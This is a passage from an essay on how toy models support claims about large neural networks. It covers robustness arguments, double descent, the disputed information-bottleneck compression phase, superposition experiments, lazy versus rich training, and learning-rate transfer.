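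His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants, which ruled out the unusual shape of the original grains as the cause. He then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Later experiments with different liquids, containers and lighting ruled out further explanations. By the early twentieth century, the only remaining explanation was that unseen movements in the liquid pushed the particles around.

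In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) contrasts models with experiments such as Brown's, where moving molecules explain why he saw the particles move. If several epidemic models predict that a vaccine will eradicate a disease, the vaccine's real effectiveness explains those predictions only if the models are good at detecting it. Harris concludes that Schupbach's account can't show that a result holds in the target when the models make incompatible assumptions about that target.

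This objection is convincing, but Schupbach's idea still has a narrower use. Even if large networks learn in stages, that wouldn't explain why a toy model's equations have solutions with stages. A possible explanation is that the model's layers multiply together and their weights start small, and researchers can rule out rival explanations by varying the other assumptions. They then need separate evidence that large networks start with small enough weights.

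### How much is the agreement of three models worth?

Suppose an effect found in large networks would certainly appear in each of three toy models, whereas an artifact would appear in each with probability 0.3. If the models' errors are independent, an artifact appears in all three with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Agreement is then 1/0.027, or about 37, times as likely if the effect is real. This likelihood ratio would raise a theorist's confidence in the effect from 10% to about 80%.

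If the artifact would come from an assumption all three models share, it would appear in all of them or in none. The likelihood ratio is then only 1/0.3, or about 3.3, the same as for a single model, and the theorist's confidence rises from 10% to 27%.

Theorists usually don't know which of these cases applies. If they think there is a 20% chance that any artifact would come from a shared assumption, the ratio is about 12. Adding more models with the same assumption can never raise it above 17, but adding one model without that assumption raises it to about 41.

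The calculation overstates the evidence in two ways. Toy models can miss real effects, as Ising's line of arrows did. If each model shows a real effect with probability 0.8, the ratio for three independent models falls from 37 to 19. Theorists may also leave out models that don't show the effect. Suppose a theorist tries ten independent models and reports three that show it. Even if the effect were an artifact, at least three of the ten would show it 62% of the time, so the ratio is only 1.6.

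Schupbach doubts that models are often independent, even in good robustness analyses, because two models that differ in one assumption share most of their possible errors. Simon and colleagues observe that universal behaviour in large networks has become more apparent as practitioners have converged on best practices, so some of the agreement among these networks may also come from what they share.

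### Simple structure before complex structure

Many kinds of network learn simple structure first, just as deep linear networks learn their stronger modes first. Theories of training from very small initial weights, which also cover some nonlinear networks, describe a series of plateaus, with the network gaining one component between each plateau and the next. Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues found in 2019 that a linear classifier could account for almost all of the early improvement in ordinary image classifiers. Nora Belrose and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models learn the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences before more complicated patterns.

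The linear networks and the small-initialization theories both assume that layers multiply together and that weights start near zero, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond what either provides alone. The experiments on ordinary networks add more because they drop several assumptions at once.

| Assumption | Variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened inputs | Ordinary images and text | Simple structure still comes first |
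| Squared loss | Cross-entropy in language models | Simple structure still comes first |
| No nonlinear operations | Ordinary classifiers and language models | A similar order, with other definitions of "simple" |
| Very small initial weights | Larger initial weights in a linear network | Same order, but the stages overlap |
| At least two trained layers | One layer, whitened inputs | No order |
| At least two trained layers | One layer, unwhitened inputs | An order, but no plateaus |
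| Gradient-based training | None in these comparisons | Unknown |

The stages overlap more when the modes start larger. For modes of strength 4 and 1, when the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached 0.8% of its final strength if both started at 0.001, and 22% if both started at 0.1.

Removing the second layer from a linear network with whitened inputs makes the order disappear. This is similar to the control runs Lehtinen describes, in which climate scientists leave the increase in carbon dioxide out of a climate model and find that it no longer reproduces the observed warming of about 1°C.

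But with unwhitened inputs, a one-layer network does learn in order. It learns half of a component in time 0.69τ/λ, where λ is the variance of the inputs in that direction. In photographs, broad patterns of light and dark vary more than fine details, so the network learns them first. Kernel models also learn in this kind of order. By Lehtinen's rules, deriving a result without its supposed cause should lower our confidence that the cause is necessary. The order in which a large network learns is therefore poor evidence that small initial weights are responsible. Plateaus followed by sudden drops are better evidence, though there may be other rival explanations besides the linear one-layer and kernel models.

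### Double descent

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named double descent in 2019. In this pattern, test error falls as models grow, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, then falls again. The threshold is the size at which a model can just fit every training example.

Linear regression is enough to produce double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gains features. Suppose there are 100 training examples with independent Gaussian inputs. The target depends equally on ten features, which together contribute a variance of 1, and the labels contain noise with variance 0.1. A model using five of these features has an average squared test error of 0.63, and one using all ten has an error of 0.11. Adding irrelevant features raises the error to 0.20 with 50 features in total and 9.9 with 98. With almost as many features as examples, the model can fit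 the noisy labels only by using extreme weights. Beyond 100 features, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the set with the smallest norm. The error falls to 0.64 with 150 features.

The effect also occurs in random-features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random initial values. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found it in convolutional networks and Transformers in 2019.

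| Assumption | Variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian inputs | Photographs and text | The peak remains |
| Linear model | Random features and deep networks | The peak remains |
| Squared loss | Cross-entropy | The peak remains but can move to another size |
| Noisy labels or missing features | Linear regression with neither | No peak |
| Little or no penalty on large weights | Linear regression with the best penalty | No peak |
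| Training until the model fits a fixed dataset | None in these comparisons | Unknown |

In the regression example, the best penalty lowers the error with 100 features to about 0.37 and removes the peak. Noise also affects the peak in deep networks. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 without added label noise, the test error levelled off near the threshold, and adding noise turned this plateau into a peak.

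The peak is more robust than the idea that the largest model is best. In the regression example, the error rises again to 1.01 with 1,000 features, far above the 0.11 of the ten-feature model. But in Song Mei and Andrea Montanari's analysis of random features, the largest models do best if the labels contain little enough noise. The ranking of small and large models depends on details of the toy model, as do the endless cycles in Volterra's equations.

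The agreement among these models is good evidence that a model near the interpolation threshold will have a peak in test error if it fits noisy data closely and has little regularization. A large language model that sees most of its training text only once doesn't fit that text closely, so the agreement gives no reason to expect a peak as such language models grow. Double descent does occur in Transformers under other conditions.

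## How can a simplified setup produce an effect of its own making?

An artifact is a result that the simplified setup or the measuring method produces but that does not occur in the target. Artifacts can come from any of five parts of a study.

| Source | How it produces an effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Inputs or labels contain a pattern that nobody intended | A rounding error left MNIST digits half a pixel off centre, and networks adapt to it |
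| Network | A design choice forces or prevents a behaviour | Dividing the output by √n keeps the features of very wide networks fixed |
| Training settings | The loss, the optimizer or the arithmetic changes what the network learns | 32-bit rounding stops some networks from grokking |
| Measuring method | The score changes although the network's behaviour doesn't | Linear CKA rises with width even for unrelated representations |
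| Choice of what to report | Readers see an unrepresentative selection | A theorist tries ten toy models and reports the three that show an effect |

Selection can mislead even when researchers disclose it. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study that trained small recurrent networks, which process their inputs one step at a time, to repeat each input after a delay. The study analysed the geometric arrangements found in its best networks, but only about 8% to 54% of the trained networks had them, depending on the experiment.

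If the measuring method or the selection is at fault, the effect may not exist even in the toy model. If the effect comes from the data, the network or the training settings, it is real in the toy model, and the mistake is to expect it in the target. But an effect that depends on a setting is not always an artifact. For example, superposition disappears when features are no longer sparse, but the features of language models probably are sparse.

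### The compression phase

One of the best-known disputes over an artifact in deep learning concerns mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If X is a network's input and T is the list of values in one of its layers, the mutual information is

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

The entropy H(T) measures how uncertain we are about T, in bits, and H(T|X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know X. An ordinary network always gives the same T for the same X, so H(T|X) is zero and the mutual information equals H(T).

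Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured how much information each layer contained about the input and about the correct label during training. The inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, each with a yes-or-no label. The hidden layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2 and used the tanh function, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate these amounts of information, they sorted each neuron's values into 30 equal bins. They repeated the experiment with 50 random starts.

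The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input for thousands more. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second period the compression phase and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. They believed compression was largely why deep learning avoids overfitting. They saw the same two phases on a second task and expected them to be general, though they wrote that larger problems should be checked. One of their results fitted the theory poorly. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, compression reduced the information about the label, and they blamed most of the overfitting on it.

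### How binning creates compression

If a layer gives each of the 4,096 inputs its own value, the layer has log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits of information about the input. Training can push those values closer together, but the information stays at 12 bits as long as they all stay different.

A binned estimate of the information can still fall. Suppose three inputs reach a tanh neuron as 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The neuron outputs 0.29, 0.38 and 0.46, which fall into three different bins. If training makes the weights ten times larger, the same inputs reach the neuron as 3, 4 and 5, and the outputs are 0.995, 0.9993 and 0.9999. All three now fall into the top bin, which starts at 0.933. The outputs still differ, but they are identical after binning. If every value in a layer of three neurons falls into the top or bottom bin, only 2³ = 8 combinations of bins are possible. The estimate can then be at most 3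 bits, although the true information is still 12 bits.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, a paper first presented in 2018, isolated this effect in a model with one hidden tanh neuron. Its input follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and a single weight w multiplies the input. With 30 bins, their formula gives these values:

| Weight w | Inputs in the two end bins | Binned information |
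|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 bits |

As the weight grows, the estimate rises and then falls toward 1 bit, although the neuron never gives two inputs the same output. The limit is 1 bit because the end bins show only whether the input was positive or negative. The estimate tends to rise and fall in the same way when a tanh network is trained. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights can compute only nearly linear functions and needs larger weights to learn anything else.

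ReLU has no upper limit, so large values spread out instead of crowding together. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the original result with tanh, then trained ReLU networks on the same task. The estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and these networks still generalized well. Consistent with the same explanation, softsign, which flattens more gradually than tanh, produced less compression, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, produced none.

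The ReLU experiment changed the bins as well as the activation function, because values without an upper limit don't fit into bins between −1 and 1. Saxe and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment that kept the tanh network and changed only the bins. They spaced them evenly along each neuron's total input instead of its output, which makes the bins much narrower near outputs of −1 and 1. Compression disappeared in most layers. When they made the bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers near the output lost information, toward the end of training, when tanh values became too close for the computer to distinguish.

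Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in gradient descent causes compression and whether compression helps networks generalize. Tanh networks compressed just as much when trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted, while some linear networks generalized without compressing.

Networks need to ignore irrelevant inputs, but Saxe and colleagues found that they can do this without a separate compression phase. They trained a linear network on 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The hidden layer's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was still learning from the relevant ones. The layer's total information about the input showed no compression.

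### The reply and later measurements

According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022), the original authors, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, replied during the public peer review that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators, one based on smoothing and one on distances between neighbouring values. With both, they again found compression in tanh layers but not in ReLU layers.

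Later studies also disagreed. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reported both phases in a ReLU network trained on MNIST. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019) found compression mostly on the training data. Early stopping, a common way to prevent overfitting, tended to end training before compression began. Compression may therefore be linked to overfitting, which is nearly the opposite of the original claim.

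A better estimator can't settle this disagreement. In an ordinary network, the true information is infinite if the inputs are continuous, and it normally stays at its maximum if they come from a finite list. The estimators measure how tightly a layer's values cluster, at a resolution the researcher chooses. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of this work, calls this clustering geometric compression and concludes that it seems neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

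Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by rounding every neuron's value to one of at most 256 levels during training. The network itself therefore discarded information, and they could calculate the exact amount. On the original task, among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed in tanh networks, and none did in ReLU networks. The output layer compressed in both.

They concluded that the original findings were not artifacts of binning, which seems too generous. Their experiment shows real compression in a tanh network that rounds its values coarsely, but the 2017 networks did no such rounding, and most layers in Saxe and colleagues' replication kept all 12 bits. The compression reported in 2017 was therefore mostly an artifact of measurement. The compression in the rounded networks depends on tanh, which modern networks rarely use in their hidden layers.

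### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Researchers made a different kind of mistake with the network from the earlier discussion of superposition, which seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. They measured its loss correctly, but the labels contained something unintended.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to test a method for splitting trained weights into components that each do one job. The network receives 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time, with the rest spread evenly between −1 and 1. It must output x + ReLU(x) for each input x, but it has only 50 ReLU neurons. One neuron can compute the ReLU of one input perfectly, so the obvious strategy is to handle 50 inputs and ignore the other 50.

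Under this naive strategy, an active input that the network ignores is negative half the time, which causes no error, and positive half the time, when the squared error averages 1/3. The average loss for an ignored input is therefore 1/6. Half the inputs are ignored, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Braun and colleagues described it as computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

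The problem lay in how the network handled the x in x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix turns the 100 inputs into a list of 1,000 numbers, and its transpose turns the list back into 100 outputs. A residual connection carries the list past the neurons, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLU part. This would work exactly if the matrix gave the inputs perpendicular directions. But two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so each output also receives a little of every other active input.

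Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, first presented at a 2025 workshop, showed that the neurons were therefore learning a different target:

ReLU(x) + Mx

The mixing matrix M contains the unwanted overlaps with their signs reversed. The mixture, which Bhagat and colleagues call noise, is the same for every example, so a network can learn it. It also appears to make the task harder, since ignoring it would add 99 × 0.001 × 1/3, or about 0.03, to a network's loss per input. To find out what the mixture did, they trained 50 neurons directly on this target and varied M.

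| Training target | Result on sparse inputs |
|---|---|
| M from the original random matrix | Loss below the naive 0.083 |
| M filled with unrelated random numbers | Loss below the naive 0.083 |
| Random M with entries of increasing size | Loss falls until the typical entry is about 0.03, then rises |
| M = 0 | No improvement on the naive loss |
| Training with M, then further training with M = 0 | Loss returns to the naive level immediately |

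Setting M = 0 leaves only the 100 functions the network was supposed to compute, and the network's advantage then disappeared. The last experiment shows that the mixture does not merely help training find a solution that would also work without the mixture.

Bhagat and colleagues also found that the neurons mostly read from and wrote to 50 of the 100 main directions of M. Weights they built from M alone also beat the naive loss, though by less than trained weights did. They didn't fully work out how the trained network uses the mixture, and Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. Even so, the original interpretation fails, because a network that computed the 100 functions efficiently should have kept its advantage on clean labels.

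### A result that depends on one exponent

These experiments left open whether training could produce the kind of sharing that Braun and colleagues thought they had found. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and varied the exponent in the loss. Heimersheim also worked on both earlier papers.

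With squared error, the network again computed only half of the functions. The standard deviation of the errors on the 100 functions, divided by their mean, was 0.999. This ratio would be 1 if half the functions had no error and the other half had equal errors. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 in place of 2, the ratio fell to between 0.028 and 0.046, so the network had about the same error on all 100 functions. The ratio varied by at most 0.003 across ten random seeds.

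The exponent can change which solution is best. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and ignore another, missing it by 1, or share its capacity between them and miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so ignoring a function is better, but with fourth powers the totals are 1 and about 0.82, which makes sharing better.

The fourth-power network gives each input its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by putting the values produced by one input onto another input's neurons. The network's largest output switched to the second input's in every pair they tried. This is much stronger evidence of sharing than a low loss, because it tests the proposed mechanism directly. The naive strategy's loss was also 28 times the trained network's, a far wider margin than in the original experiment.

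The network trained on a fourth-power loss shows that training can produce computation in superposition, but the effect disappears when the exponent returns to 2. It is therefore hard to say what either network implies about language models, which train on cross-entropy. Cross-entropy doesn't directly score the functions that hidden layers compute, and neither exponent is an obvious substitute for it.

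### How to catch an artifact

The most direct check is to vary each convenience separately. Saxe and colleagues could remove the compression phase by changing either the saturated neurons or the coarse bins. Changing only the bins was more informative, because the network and its training stayed the same. Some effects appear only when two settings change together, so it can be worth trying every combination. Five conveniences with two options each give 32 combinations, which is few enough to run for most toy models.

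Researchers also need a control in which the effect should be absent. The clean labels were that control for the 50-neuron network, and training on the full dataset was the control for the claim that randomness causes compression. Shi and colleagues give two examples of why such controls matter in interpreting networks. In one study, the inputs that most strongly activated a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activated a trained neuron. A theoretical analysis showed that researchers can already read off whether any two features are both present from suitable random one-layer networks. Finding such a pattern or being able to read off such pairs in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training produced it.

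A second measuring method helps if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Saxe and colleagues used three estimators that agreed, but each assumed bins or noise that the network lacked, so their agreement could not show that information was lost. Two measurements of the 50-neuron network also agreed but were misleading. The loss was low and the network handled all its inputs about equally well, but the mixture in the labels caused both results. An intervention such as moving values between neurons is a better second method because it tests a claim about how the network works.

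Reporting results over a range of settings can show that what looks like one effect is two. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Bhagat and colleagues tested each network at many levels of sparsity and found two solutions. Networks trained on sparse inputs spread each function over several neurons. Networks trained with at least about 20% of inputs active used one neuron for each of about half the functions and added a constant to the other outputs. Both kinds of network beat the naive loss at their training sparsity, so they looked like a single solution on the original curve.

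## How can experiments connect a toy setting to a realistic one?

A small network trained on points in a plane and an image generator trained on photographs differ in dozens of ways. If they behave differently, any of those differences could be responsible. In a bridging experiment, researchers test intermediate settings between the two and record where the behaviour changes.

### Changing one feature at a time

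Liu calls this method interpolation. Researchers can start by simplifying the realistic system or complicating the toy one, but they should change one feature at a time, in small steps. If the two systems behave differently, the behaviour must change somewhere between them, abruptly or gradually, and where it changes points to the difference that matters.

In one of Liu's examples, a diffusion model showed an interesting effect on CIFAR-10. A student reproduced it with a small network and two-dimensional data, but couldn't tell whether the mechanism was the same, and the measure that worked in the toy setting didn't work on images. Liu suggested keeping the full diffusion network and cutting CIFAR-10 to one prototype image per class, ten images in all. If the toy explanation works in this setting, researchers can add images until it fails. If it fails with ten images, they can keep those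 images and shrink the network.

Liu describes this design but gives no result. The design also changes both the variety and the number of images, since ten pictures are less varied and far fewer than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and a large network can easily memorize ten pictures. Researchers could separate the two changes by training on 50,000 slightly altered copies of the ten prototypes, which would reduce the variety while keeping the number of images the same.

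Sometimes it is easier to start with the realistic setting and simplify it. Another of Liu's students built a simple dataset to reproduce a large model's strange behaviour, but the resulting behaviour was different, and making the dataset more complicated didn't help. The team then noticed that the real data had a parameter they could adjust to make the data simpler.

### From rich to lazy training with one multiplier

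Multiplying a network's output by a constant α can move the network between the rich and lazy regimes, with training becoming lazy when α is large. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used this scaling in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, and Kumar and colleagues later used it in their grokking experiments.

For example, in one version of the two-weight network, the output for x = 1 is α(ab − 1), where a and b both start at 1, so the output starts at zero. To reach a target of 2, training has to raise ab to 1 + 2/α. The linear approximation replaces the output with α((a − 1) + (b − 1)), which reaches 2 when both weights equal 1 + 1/α. Putting those weights into the real network shows how accurate the approximation is.

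| α | Final value of each weight | Real output with the linear approximation's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 2.01 |

The error in the last column is exactly 1/α. Chizat and colleagues proved a similar result for smooth models in general. If the initial output is zero and the training time is fixed, both the distance the weights move and the gap between the real and linearized outputs shrink at least as fast as 1/α. A network of any width can therefore be lazy.

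Simon and colleagues illustrate the two regimes with a student network that learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher has three hidden neurons and the student has 200, and both take two-dimensional inputs. The student's output is

f(x) = (α/200) · (a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a₂₀₀ReLU(w₂₀₀·x))

With α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grow and turn until they cluster around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, they hardly move, but the loss still falls. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the student has learned the teacher's features.

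This experiment reproduces one by Chizat and colleagues, who used 20 student neurons and varied the size of the initial weights instead of α. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the two changes are equivalent, because doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. In a version with 100-dimensional inputs, the test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the linearized model's loss.

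Chizat and colleagues then did the same in VGG-11, a standard image classifier, raising α from 1 to 10 million in powers of ten. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell sharply and then levelled off. A wider VGG-11 classified 89.7% of the test images correctly after normal training and 61.7% after lazy training. For a wide ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

Feature learning does not fully explain these gaps, because the lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% even on their own training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which makes some parts of the linearized problem train extremely slowly. Fixed features can also do much better, since another method with fixed random features scored 84.2%. The lazy networks' low scores therefore come partly from slow training and poorly suited features.

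### When does the linear approximation start to work?

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, found much closer agreement between networks and their linear approximations. They trained both a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer and its linear approximation on all of CIFAR-10's training images. Throughout training, the two had similar accuracy and gave similar outputs for individual images.

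Lee and colleagues used very wide layers and small learning rates, which favour linear behaviour. They proved an upper bound on the gap between a network and its linear approximation. For a fixed dataset, this bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the width, so quadrupling the width halves it. In their experiments, the gap also grew with the number of training examples, so a width that is enough for a small dataset may be too small for a large one.

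Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, looked for when in training the linear approximation starts to work. They trained ResNet20, a common image classifier, normally up to a chosen epoch, then replaced it with its linear approximation around the current weights and trained only that. Switching at epoch 0 gives the usual neural tangent kernel, with its random initial features.

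Waiting three or four epochs before linearizing the network cut the test error to a third or less. After 30 to 90 epochs, the linearized network essentially matched one trained normally for all 200. Fort and colleagues stopped each linearized run at its lowest test error, which slightly favours linearization, so the true point at which the two match may come somewhat later.

The theory behind the linear approximation assumes a tiny learning rate as well as great width, so violating either assumption could have caused the early failure. To test the role of the learning rate, Fort and colleagues switched some runs to normal training at a very low learning rate. These runs still did better than linearized ones when the switch came in the first few epochs, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. The advantage disappeared for later switches.

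Fort and colleagues also copied a partly trained network and trained the copies on different random batches. Copies made in the first two or three epochs ended up in separate solutions, with a barrier of high error on the straight line between their weights. Copies made later had no such barrier. The barrier and the advantage of nonlinear training disappeared at about the same time, although this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. They found similar results in other image networks and on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

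### Replacing photographs with their statistics

Researchers can also keep the network and simplify the data. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) begins with a toy model with a single neuron and two classes of inputs. It shows that the neuron first uses only the difference between the class means, then also the covariance within each class, and finally higher-order statistics.

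Suppose two features each have means that differ by 2 between the classes, but the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. If the features are independent and Gaussian, a classifier that uses only the means weights them equally and gets 74% of examples right. A classifier that also uses the variances gives the noisier feature one-ninth as much weight as the other and gets 85% right. Both classifiers separate the classes with a straight line, so the improvement comes from using more information about the data rather than from learning a more complicated kind of function.

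The calculation for one neuron doesn't extend easily even to two-layer networks. Refinetti and colleagues therefore tested the idea on larger networks by building artificial versions of CIFAR-10. They trained copies of ResNet18 from the same initial weights on either real or artificial images, then tested every copy on real images.

| Training images | What they preserve | How long test accuracy matches training on real images |
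|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples for each class | Mean and covariance | About 50 steps |
| Images from a generative adversarial network for each class | Mean, covariance and some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 steps |
| Images from a diffusion model, labelled by another network | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 steps |

With 128 images per step, 2,000 steps amount to about five of the 200 epochs. During the first 50 steps, everything useful that ResNet18 learned was available from means and covariances alone. Refinetti and colleagues found that four other designs, including a vision Transformer, also learned simpler statistics first. Random initial weights might have favoured simple statistics, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a network already trained on ImageNet. It learned faster but in the same order.

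The step from Gaussian samples to generated images is too large by Liu's rule. The ideal smaller step would use a dataset that matches the third-order statistics and has no structure beyond them, but no such distribution exists, because any distribution with structure beyond its mean and covariance has infinitely many higher-order terms. The generated images therefore differ from the Gaussian samples in many ways at once, so the experiment can't show which higher-order statistics ResNet18 used next.

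Nora Belrose and colleagues extended the idea to text in 2024, when they found that language models learn token frequencies before longer patterns. The 2026 work on the consistency of diffusion models extends it to fully trained image generators, where a linear model that uses only means and covariances accounted for much of the agreement between generators.

### Does an idealization have to be removable?

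None of these experiments recovers a complete description of a large network, which some philosophers take McMullin's defence of idealization to require. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object that scientists rarely begin with a complete description and simplify it, so they usually have no steps to reverse. Angela Potochnik argues that scientists make little effort to remove idealizations and often have no reason to.

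Luo and Chua agree that full reversal is too strict a demand, since no science has a complete description of its targets. But they think scientists still have to check their idealizations, which they can do by showing that an idealized model is close, in the respects that matter, to a more realistic model, even if that model is also idealized. They describe three procedures, with examples from physics that have counterparts in deep learning.

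**Intra-model de-idealization** varies a parameter within one family of models. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them. Johannes van der Waals's equation adds a constant for each, and setting both to zero recovers the ideal gas law. Width plays the same role for neural networks, and Lee and colleagues bound the error of the linear approximation as a function of width. Simon and colleagues describe a broader belief among theorists, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous fluid. They add that the hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

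**Inter-model de-idealization** means looking for the same feature in models that can't be turned into one another by changing a parameter. Physicists first found singularities in black-hole models with perfect symmetry and suspected that the symmetry had produced them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later used a different definition of a singularity to prove that singularities occur without that symmetry. Similarly, Refinetti and colleagues derived the order in which a single neuron uses statistics, then found a version of that order in ResNet18 by a different method. The link is looser than in physics because "higher-order statistics" refers to a specific correction in the single neuron but to whatever the generators captured in ResNet18.

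The more realistic model can come from another field, but the mathematical similarity then needs a physical interpretation. For instance, physicists support the claim that gravitational waves carry energy by comparing them with electromagnetic waves. In deep learning, theorists describe the noise in stochastic gradient descent with the kind of equation used for random motion in physics, and treat the learning rate divided by the batch size as a temperature. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves this temperature unchanged, so training should follow nearly the same path in half as many steps, and practitioners often find that it does. Simon and colleagues' comparison of lazy and rich training with the elastic and plastic deformation of materials is helpful but doesn't provide a similar test.

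**Measurement de-idealization** compares successive versions of a model with measurements. Newton's first calculation of how the Moon's orbit rotates gave only about half the observed rate, and Alexis Clairaut removed the discrepancy by carrying the calculation one step further. Luo and Chua emphasize that the pattern of remaining errors should guide each refinement. Fort and colleagues' experiments fit this description fairly well, because the linear approximation's errors came mainly from the first few epochs, and letting the features train during those epochs removed much of the error. But Luo and Chua want a sustained history of improvement across many settings, and these experiments covered only a few image networks.

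This procedure is the easiest to abuse, because a theorist who adds an adjustable number at each step can make almost any model approach the measurements, as the rival explanations of scaling laws show. Agreement with the measurements is stronger evidence for the model if theory fixes the size of each refinement in advance.

### Tuning small networks to train large ones

Engineers now routinely use small networks to choose learning rates for large ones. Training a large model with a poor learning rate wastes a lot of compute, and trying many rates at full size takes too much. The maximal update parameterization lets them tune the rate on a narrow network instead.

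Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. A hidden unit in a network of width n adds up about n inputs, and the changes to its weights tend to push its value in the same direction, so one step changes that value by about nη. To keep this change the same at every width, η for the hidden layers has to be proportional to 1/n. If the best rate is 0.004 at a width of 256, this rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 4,096. Other rules set the size of the initial weights and scale the output by 1/n instead of 1/√n, which keeps wide networks from becoming lazy.

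These rules let experiments better isolate the effect of width when comparing small and large networks. With the standard scaling, widening a network also changes how far its features move at a given learning rate.

*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on large language models. Settings tuned on a model with 13 million parameters gave better results than the published ones for BERT-large, which has 350 million, and the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Settings tuned on a model with 40 million parameters did the same for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. Published results are an imperfect baseline because the training runs may have differed in other ways. The experiments on Wikipedia text, where the best learning rate stayed nearly constant across widths,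 are more direct evidence.

A later test, *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), varied more than a dozen design choices in Transformers with up to 1.2 billion parameters. It also included a larger experiment with up to 10 billion parameters and 190 billion tokens. The transferred learning rates were close to the best ones in most settings, but not all.

The theory behind the method describes networks of infinite width, but Simon and colleagues point out that the width of real networks is far smaller than the size of their datasets. Transfer is useful only if the best setting stabilizes in networks narrow enough to train with little compute. Work from 2024 and 2025 suggests that a few statistics that approximately determine the best settings stabilize quickly as width grows.

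Scaling depth requires separate rules. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to a running total. To keep this total from growing indefinitely as they add layers, theorists can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by the square root of the depth. Both choices give a stable limit, but Transformers scaled in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions, and theorists don't yet know which limit is more important to study.

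## What makes a toy task worth studying?

Bridging experiments take a lot of work, so it is worth choosing the toy task carefully. Six properties make a task more useful.

A toy task should have a known correct solution, so that researchers can check how a network gets its answers as well as how often it is right. Nanda and colleagues could recognize the sines and cosines in their network because trigonometry offers a way to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nobody can write down a similar solution for recognizing a cat.

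A toy task's difficulty should be adjustable, preferably through a single number. A task that every network solves, or that every network fails, can't help distinguish between two designs or two explanations. In a recall task from *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the network reads a list of m bits and must return the bit at a given position. Raising m from 4 to 128 makes the task harder without changing its rule.

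The effect should also occur in the large networks that the toy model is meant to explain, because otherwise even a complete explanation covers only the toy network. Much of the work on the compression phase studied an effect that depended on tanh neurons and coarse bins.

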